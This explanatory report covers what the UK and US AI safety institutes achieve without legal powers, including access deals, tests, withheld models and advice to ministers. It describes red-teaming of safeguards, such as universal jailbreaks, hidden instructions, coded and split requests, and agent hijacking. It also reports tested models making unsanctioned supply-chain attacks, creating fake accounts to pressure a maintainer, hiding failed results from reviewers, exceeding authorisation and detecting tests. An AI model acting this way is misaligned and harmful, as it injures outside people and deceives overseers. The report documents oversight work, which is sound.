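# How Much Influence Staff at AI Safety Institutes Have Without Legal Powers

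## What the UK and US institutes are and what they cannot compel

The AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise officials on the risks. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, most of which come from a few American companies. Neither body is a regulator, and neither has the legal power to demand information, order a change to a product or fine a company that refuses. They depend on companies to give them access voluntarily and on governments to take their advice.

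### The UK institute

The British government founded its institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and built it on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The department reasoned that AI companies ran most tests on their own models, without a common standard, and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

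The department said the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's listed topics also show a change of emphasis. In 2023 the government planned early tests for biased outputs and discrimination, alongside tests for misuse, weak safeguards and loss of control. By mid-2026 the research areas on the institute's website included cyber misuse, safeguards and whether people can keep control of AI systems that do not behave as intended. The list still included persuasion and the resilience of society, but no longer included bias.

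The institute also changed departments on 22 July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science and technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announced an AI Taskforce to drive overall AI strategy. At the end of November, the institute's website footer still named the old department, beneath a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) from the directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The institute is a non-statutory body, meaning that no act of Parliament sets out its functions, so a prime minister can move it by announcement and could shrink it the same way.

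The best figures on the institute's size are its own, which give it £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also put the number of technical specialists at more than 100 in a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The institute also has priority access to publicly funded supercomputers and more than £15 million to award in research grants.

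### The US center

The American body has had three names in three years. President Joe Biden's administration set it up under a 2023 executive order as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, according to a timeline on the EA Crux Project, a wiki, but the institute continued. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to NIST's news pages. By early November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name is official and is the title of the center's page on NIST's website.

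The mission changed along with the names. NIST now describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Its staff write guidelines, help companies develop voluntary standards, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also assess foreign adversaries' models, which in practice has meant Chinese ones. The center is also meant to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task with no counterpart in the UK institute's founding paper. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the center kept evaluating models even though observers had expected a turn from safety to acceleration in 2025.

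The center is formally part of NIST, but its position in practice is less clear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The center's last permanent director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director.

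The center is far smaller than its British counterpart. The Associated Press called it "tiny", mentioned departures, and put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. NIST's page on the center gives no headcount. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the same sum as a ceiling, "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026. It also reports that a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year, which the bill's sponsor called "insufficient". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the center's current operational budget higher, at $15 million. It estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year, roughly what the UK institute already gets, to do everything assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan.

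### What a voluntary access agreement covers

Both bodies get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, from which companies can withdraw. The US center made its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older deals were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. The center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan.

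The fullest public description of the agreements is NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements provide for testing before and after a model's release, and for joint research. Companies "frequently" supply versions in which the safeguards against helping with harmful requests are reduced or removed. This matters because a tester who keeps meeting refusals learns how well the refusals hold up, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. The announcement mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as a consequence of a bad result.

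The public knows who the partners are, what kinds of work the agreements allow, and that there had been more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased and that NIST did not name. The announcement does not include the contract text or specify a notice period before a release, a minimum time with a model, who may publish the results, or a company's obligations to the government if a test finds something dangerous. Outsiders cannot tell from it how long the center had a given model or whether the developer changed anything after the tests.

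A second American channel is even more opaque. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. This framework is also voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* pointed out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it when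 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

The UK institute describes its arrangements in general terms. On its website, it says that it has pre-release access to leading models and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, which let its staff "support their safety-related decisions". It correctly describes these decisions as the companies' own.

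### From finding a risk to reducing it

Finding a danger in a model does not make anyone safer until somebody acts on it. The UK and US institutes control only some of the steps between discovery and action.

| Step | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| See a model whose weights are public | Alone | Alone |
| See an unreleased model | Needs the company's consent | Needs the company's consent |
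| Test it | Alone, within the access the company gives | Alone, within the access the company gives |
| Report to the company and to government | Alone | Alone for its own tests; the NSA director decides what developers learn from the classified process |
| Report to the public | Mostly alone, though it answers to ministers | Needs the administration's consent |
| Require a fix | No power; the company decides | No power; the company decides |
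| Stop a release | No power; the company decides | No power; the company decides |

The top row covers the only testing an institute can begin without anyone's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and the US center has evaluated several Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Testers can also buy ordinary access to a commercial model, but only after its release and with its safeguards on. The strongest models are closed, and a finding could change them most easily before release, when an institute needs the company's consent to test them.

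That consent can lapse, as it did in September 2026, when companies withheld models from the UK institute. Narayan told Parliament the following month that ministers had been working with "the labs and the US government" to retain pre-release access, and that the institute's scientists were now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The US government's involvement suggests that the companies alone did not control access.

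The two bodies differ most in publication. In June 2026, after press reports that the White House had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to ask officials there to let the research out "to the extent possible" (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). The center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in mid-June, is public, and by early December NIST had also put out guidance under the center's new name, including a draft on how to measure the extra help that AI gives to people attempting harmful tasks. The Associated Press therefore slightly overstated the case when it reported by November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But the episode established that the center needs permission to publish. This is a serious loss for a body that cannot order a fix, because publishing findings is one of its few ways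 to put pressure on a company.

The Associated Press story described how the United States handles car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyzes the data, shares it with the public and sets national safety standards, so one agency covers most of the steps in the table. In AI, the institutes do the testing, but others decide about the remaining steps.

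### Trust, control and the meaning of influence

Some see the lack of powers as an asset. They think companies are more willing to give an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to scientists who cannot fine them than to an enforcement agency, so the scientists learn more. Budd said the center's partnerships with the leading labs had made its experts a "trusted resource" for AI companies. The UK institute's founders hoped it would be a "trusted intermediary" between firms that competition law and commercial secrecy keep apart.

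The opposing view is that a company free to refuse also decides what the testers see and what happens to their findings, so it still makes the decisions that matter. Narayan conceded part of this when telling Parliament that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister held up the factory inspectorate of 1833 as a model, although its inspectors, unlike the institute's staff, had laws to enforce.

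Which view is nearer the truth depends on what companies and governments would have done anyway. Influence here therefore means counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given institute or a given person in the job. Suppose the UK institute finds a flaw in a model's safeguards and the company fixes it the next day. If the company's own testers would have found it three weeks later, the institute's influence was three weeks of reduced exposure. If they had already found it, the influence was close to nil, even if the company thanks the institute in public. If nobody would have found it before criminals did, the influence was large. The same test is harder to apply to advice, because ministers rarely explain what they would have decided without a briefing.

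An employee's influence is distinct from the institute's. To estimate it, compare the institute with that employee to the same institute with someone else in the job, or with the job vacant if it is hard to fill. In the example above, if another hire would have found the hole two days later, the employee who found it contributed two days, while the institute contributed three weeks. An effective institute can therefore be full of people who are each replaceable. Individual employees can also be hard to replace, especially in a small institute or where very few candidates have the skill.

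Some of an institute's apparent influence belongs to one person. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. This gave the institute's findings a direct route to the prime minister, but the route depended on one person holding both posts. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung was stepping back from both full-time roles but would stay involved in both areas, as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The prime minister would get a new adviser in due course, but the announcement did not reserve that job for anyone from the institute.

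## How testing changes what AI companies do, and what happens when access is withheld

The best-documented example of a company acting on test results comes from the UK institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in summer 2025. OpenAI describes this work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

### One test from start to finish

OpenAI gave the testers far more access than customers get. They received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. The company switched off some protections, including its system for banning accounts, so that the testers could probe one layer at a time.

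The institute's staff were red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. They looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat the safeguards across many harmful requests. The work began in May and continued through the July launch of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for the user, and the August launch of GPT-5. Staff from the institute and OpenAI met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The testers had about three months in all, but OpenAI did not say how long they had with the final version of either product.

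The institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's staff judged how serious each flaw was and what to do about it. The reports led to engineering fixes, changes in how the company enforced its policies, and extra training for classifiers, the models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. One group of flaws lay in product settings that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. The institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. A universal attack still existed, but developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

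The public got a summary, but OpenAI did not publish the reports themselves, say how many led to a change, or mention any that it decided not to act on.

OpenAI's own staff would probably have found some of these flaws. The company reported more than 5,000 hours of other testing of the biological safeguards, and it used other outside testers too. It also noted that the institute's special access exposed some failures that malicious users would have struggled to reach, so those fixes were less urgent than the count suggests. But it also wrote that outside experts help it find issues it "might otherwise miss". Although companies like to compliment government partners, they usually don't like to publicize flaws in their products, and this account is specific enough to be credible.

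### Other fixes from 2025

The US center's work on ChatGPT Agent is a stronger case of influence, although it involved only two flaws. The center's staff had early access to learn how the product worked, and they attacked it after its release. They found two software vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent itself, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

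OpenAI's staff would probably have taken longer to find this attack on their own. They had already tested the product internally, and the attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and the weaknesses of language models. Other people have that knowledge, so an independent researcher or a criminal might eventually have found the same attack. The center found it sooner, which mattered because people were already using the product.

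Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes attacked the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic did not say how many findings there were but listed five kinds. Testers evaded the classifiers with hidden instructions, coded text, harmful requests broken into harmless-looking pieces, and a universal jailbreak that disguised whole exchanges. They also built a system that automatically turned a weak attack into an effective one. Anthropic patched the weakness to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised text.

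The universal jailbreak led to the biggest change. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than patching the one example. Companies seldom rebuild a defense over a weakness they had already planned for, so the institutes had probably told Anthropic something new. The coded text is weaker evidence of influence, because disguising a request is an old trick and Anthropic also runs bug bounty programs that pay members of the public to find vulnerabilities.

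All of this evidence comes from organizations that benefit if the partnerships look productive. NIST, the US center's parent agency, has cited the two companies' posts as evidence of "concrete security improvements" from the center's work.

### What testers found in 2026

The 2026 record documents more findings than repairs. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the UK science department's latest annual report for the claim that the AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. That figure does not show how many the companies fixed. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated method, from February, for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By July, the institute's staff were also attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally.

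That month, models in the institute's own cyber tests took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The institute tightened the security of its test systems, and Anthropic ran its own analysis of why the model had behaved this way.

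The institute's staff then looked for the same behavior on purpose. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, they ran the model through simulated cyber evaluations and recorded how often it attacked targets outside its instructions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The staff had turned off the classifiers that should block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what a customer's version could do.

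OpenAI released the model anyway. The safety report it published with the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September and has separate sections on the UK institute's tests of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and monitorability (whether overseers can tell when it does not). The institute published its own post on the simulated attacks on 28 September.

### Whether a finding has ever stopped a release

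No company is publicly known to have delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of an institute's finding, though companies did all three in 2026. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra about a month before its release because the model had triggered safety protocols. Anthropic limited its Mythos 5.1 model to selected US organizations. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

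OpenAI's decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to being an exception. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work. *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026) reported this on 29 September, the day after the UK institute described a very similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so OpenAI may have known the result for weeks. But Jain referred to the company's own standard, and OpenAI had another reason to worry about agents exceeding their authority. Its models had entered Australian government systems, and on the same day it apologized for its handling of those incidents. The institute may have contributed to the decision, but nothing public establishes that it did.

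Companies could have delayed launches privately, since they don't have to announce an extra week spent fixing a flaw, and much of what the institutes tell them is confidential. Still, the known responses were all a fairly small burden on the companies, which patched products, retrained classifiers and, in Anthropic's case, redesigned a safeguard. No company is known to have given up a launch, which is where a legal power to stop one would matter most.

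### The December 2026 cyber results

On 1 December the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practice attacks). In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in.

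GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The conditions favored the attacker because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results show a large increase in ability since the spring, but not that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

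The AI Security Institute said its results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating of both models, the top level on the company's own risk scale. OpenAI published its assessment first. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on the evaluations behind the rating, is dated 17 November, two weeks before the institute's announcement. GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months by then. OpenAI may have seen the institute's results privately before it settled the rating, so they could have influenced it.

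Confirmation is still useful, because OpenAI grades its own models and an outside tester could have contradicted it. But it probably changed little about what OpenAI did. The results may have mattered more to potential victims. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now. Organizations can do that without OpenAI's cooperation.

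### How long the UK institute lost access

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had released the model without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed its testers. Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners.

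On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. Opus 5.5 was reportedly the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

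A senior US official told Politico that the request was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to secure American systems before letting partners see the models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official had confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

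The request put American tests first but did not forbid British ones. If a company launches as soon as the US review ends, however, the UK institute can test only a finished product. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the company to change its safeguards before launch.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Reuters relayed the story the next day (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), with no immediate comment from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories.

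The real gap was longer. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without British testing by 9 September, at least 32 days before the reported reversal. The institute must have lost access even earlier, since pre-release testing would have taken place before the launch. OpenAI's gap is harder to date. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the reported exclusion covered the models that followed on 22 September, 19 days before the Telegraph's story.

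A reversal permits companies to share models, but does not show that they did. The December cyber results show that OpenAI did. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a November model, with its safeguards off, which required OpenAI's help. The institute's access had therefore resumed by the end of November, though not necessarily before the model's release. The institute already had Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 12 October, but the reported White House request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic.

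The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The institute's October study of Mythos 5 went back to an incident in July, and in December the institute said only that it expected to test other labs' models on Zero Energy. So Anthropic's absence may have lasted well beyond 32 days.

Anthropic may not have been free to give British testers access. Bloomberg reported that the US government had blocked the company earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such a block is a problem for any proposal to require access under British law, because a company might be unable to admit British testers even if it wanted to.

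### The 2024 criticism of voluntary testing

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, criticized the voluntary system when it was six months old. *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the pre-release access it had requested. Testers who did get access usually only sent prompts to the model and read the answers, without seeing its training data. A company could also show them one version and release another, so a good result might be little evidence about the product people used.

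Its central objection was that the institute could not block a release or attach conditions to one. It compared this to testing drugs by standards the manufacturer alone had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful" when a law gives someone the power to approve products before they reach the market.

Access improved soon afterwards. Later in 2024 the UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the second test. By 2025 testers had unprotected models, internal documents and repeated access to safeguards as the companies changed them. This partly answers the complaint about versions, since some testing covered the complete product and continued after launch. However, neither company listed training data among the things it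 shared.

The fixes of 2025 also refute the strongest form of the criticism, because they show that testing without legal powers changed products, and at least one of those changes was substantial. But the Ada Lovelace Institute was right that access was fragile, as events in the autumn of 2026 confirmed. It was also right that the final decision stayed with the company, and the release of GPT-6 Astra after an adverse finding is consistent with this. Young reported that when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, welcomed the decision but said that government-approved regulators should also check safety.

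### Influence that does not depend on early access

Writing about the access dispute in November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri agreed that the UK institute could no longer take early access for granted, but argued that it has much to offer besides pre-release tests. Their main example is Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. Evaluators use it to set tasks for a model, let the model use tools, hold multi-turn conversations and score the answers, sometimes with another model as the grader.

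The institute released Inspect as open-source software in spring 2024. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, hoped it would become "a building block" for other institutes, research organizations and universities, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Several national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. The UK institute added a collection of ready-made tests in November 2024 and released more of its research software in June 2026.

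Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to support Inspect until it becomes the standard tool for public bodies, companies and independent testers. This would lower costs for new testing firms and let the institute keep its influence over how the field measures risk. They also want the institute to help write requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of certifying and testing bodies, could certify firms that meet those requirements, which would help them win public and private contracts. Beyond testing services, they suggest research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions.

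This plan has an advantage over pre-release testing because the White House cannot take Inspect away from the people who already use it. The institute's staff can keep improving it whatever Anthropic or OpenAI decides, and can run it on any model whose weights are public. But the plan needs a separate political decision, since supporting a commercial testing industry goes beyond the institute's current job as a security research body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

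Better tools would not solve the access problem for the strongest closed models. An independent firm with Inspect and an official certificate would still need OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Wide use of Inspect is also only indirect evidence of influence, because evaluators would have built or adopted something else if it did not exist. Inspect made a difference only to the extent that it made evaluations faster, better or easier to compare than they would otherwise have been, and nobody has yet shown that those gains led a company to change a model.

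## How institute staff influence ministers, legislators and the White House

Institute staff cannot compel companies to act, but they can try to persuade governments, which can pass laws, spend money and negotiate with other countries. The clearest British example is a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026, from the UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell. Burnham read from it to MPs the next day and asked the institute to publish it.

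### The letter to the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell argued that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this appears to be speeding them up. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the companies' own figures from the letter. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. If this continues, AI systems could improve their successors with little or no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

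They also argued that methods of control are not keeping up. Nobody knows how to make a model behave consistently as its developers intend, and today's techniques may not work on much stronger systems. The directors based this argument partly on their own staff's tests. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the written chain of thought. It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so its good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

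According to the letter, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five, as Woollacott reported in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). The strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

The directors began their main conclusion, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their further warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already under way. That is a reason to act before there is proof, but it also makes the forecast hard to check, because a lack of evidence is consistent with it. The test results are more reliable than the forecast, and the company figures fall somewhere in between because nobody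 outside the companies has audited them.

### What Burnham announced the next day

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what Burnham announced to the Commons Liaison Committee, a panel of MPs that questions the prime minister. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, with the leaders' summit due that November. Burnham wants governments to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

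As a result, the institute has the job of publishing details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation.

The letter can hardly have caused all this in a day. It is dated Sunday, although Constantin (2026) reports in *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* that it was written on Saturday. That Saturday Burnham was already questioning Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. Downing Street published its announcement on Monday afternoon, about ten minutes before the letter was published. A government needs more than a weekend to agree on a cabinet committee and a plan for a summit, so the letter was probably a public version of advice that Burnham had been hearing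 for some time. The Prime Minister's Office likewise attributes his concern to conversations with the institute and the heads of the labs "over recent days".

Other parts of the announcement had different causes. Britain was already due to hold the G20 presidency. Eleven days before the letter, a Commons committee had called for evidence on a global AI convention during that presidency. The £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defenses came from the Budget. Burnham had also been under pressure in Parliament since September, when the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about reports that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham accepted there were "risks to national security".

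A cyberattack also hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The department took its online services down on Thursday 26 November, three days before the date on the letter. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, but the government was inconsistent about how sure it was. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham first said the evidence "does indicate" this and then, in the same answer, that the government was "confirming" it. Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" it. The attack explains the urgent investigation, the review of every department's cyber defenses, and a planned amendment that commits the government to reviewing whether the rules in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover its own services.

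The attack does not explain why Burnham spent so much of the hearing on AI that improves itself. Criminals who use AI to break into a government department are misusing it, whereas the letter is about people losing control of AI. Burnham's emphasis on self-improving AI is the most likely sign of the institute's influence. Amodei and Hassabis could have told him much the same, but a prime minister can more easily repeat a warning from officials with their own test results than one from companies that sell AI.

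The standards work may matter more in the long run, because whoever writes the first draft sets the starting point for negotiations. But the institute's drafts will bind nobody unless governments adopt them. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both the United States and China on board. Barker (2026) doubts the timetable in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, given how much has changed in Burnham's first four months in office. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act, but the announcement only asks AI companies to be transparent and does not require anything of them.

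### How the institute reaches ministers

The strongest personal link between the institute and Downing Street weakened when Jade Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September. De Zoete also worked in Downing Street, as Rishi Sunak's AI adviser in 2023. That experience probably helps in writing a letter that a prime minister will use, but Sunak led a different party and left office in 2024, so it gives de Zoete no special claim on Burnham's time.

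The institute's place in the Cabinet Office is now a more durable link to Burnham than any one person, and the new cabinet committee will give him a regular reason to ask for the institute's evidence. The letter shows that the directors could still reach him two months after Leung stepped back.

People who leave these posts can also take their contacts to new jobs. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee raised concerns that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister and chair of the government's research agency ARIA, had accepted a global lobbying role. In the same letter, the committee asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

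The institute gives much of its advice without personal contact. In April 2026 the government wrote an open letter to business leaders about cyber threats from AI. wired-gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) cites the institute's analysis of Anthropic's Mythos as part of the background. The letter went out within weeks of the tests and asked firms to take steps in their own interest, such as improving basic security. Without the institute, the government would probably still have sent some warning, because the National Cyber Security Centre made the same point that day, but it would have had less evidence of its own about what the models could do.

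Legislators also use the institute's work, though not always as its staff might hope. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer argued that the risk was serious, quoting the institute's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI. The minister replied that existing regulators would oversee AI, informed by the institute's findings, using the institute's existence as part of the government's case that the current system could cope.

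### The law that ministers did not pass

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After the party won, Keir Starmer's government said in the King's Speech, which lists planned laws, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding. In its response to a national AI strategy called the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government also promised to turn the institute from an advisory body into a statutory one, according to the campaign group ControlAI.

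Ministers delayed the bill in 2025, reportedly in part to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. They had still not introduced it when Burnham took office in July 2026, and the institute remained a non-statutory body.

This failure is stronger evidence of the limits of advice than the November letter is of its reach. The institute had an international reputation, close contacts in Downing Street and a governing party that had promised to legislate. It is not publicly known whether its staff pressed for the bill, since civil servants are rarely free to say, but if they did, it was not enough. Advice tends to succeed when following it requires little sacrifice, as when a prime minister sets up a cabinet committee or decides a summit agenda. Passing a law takes up parliamentary time and annoys companies that the government wants to attract, and in this case it also risked a quarrel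 with Washington.

### The Commons committee's case for legal powers

The pressure for a law has since moved to Parliament. On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth*, a report on AI safety. The committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

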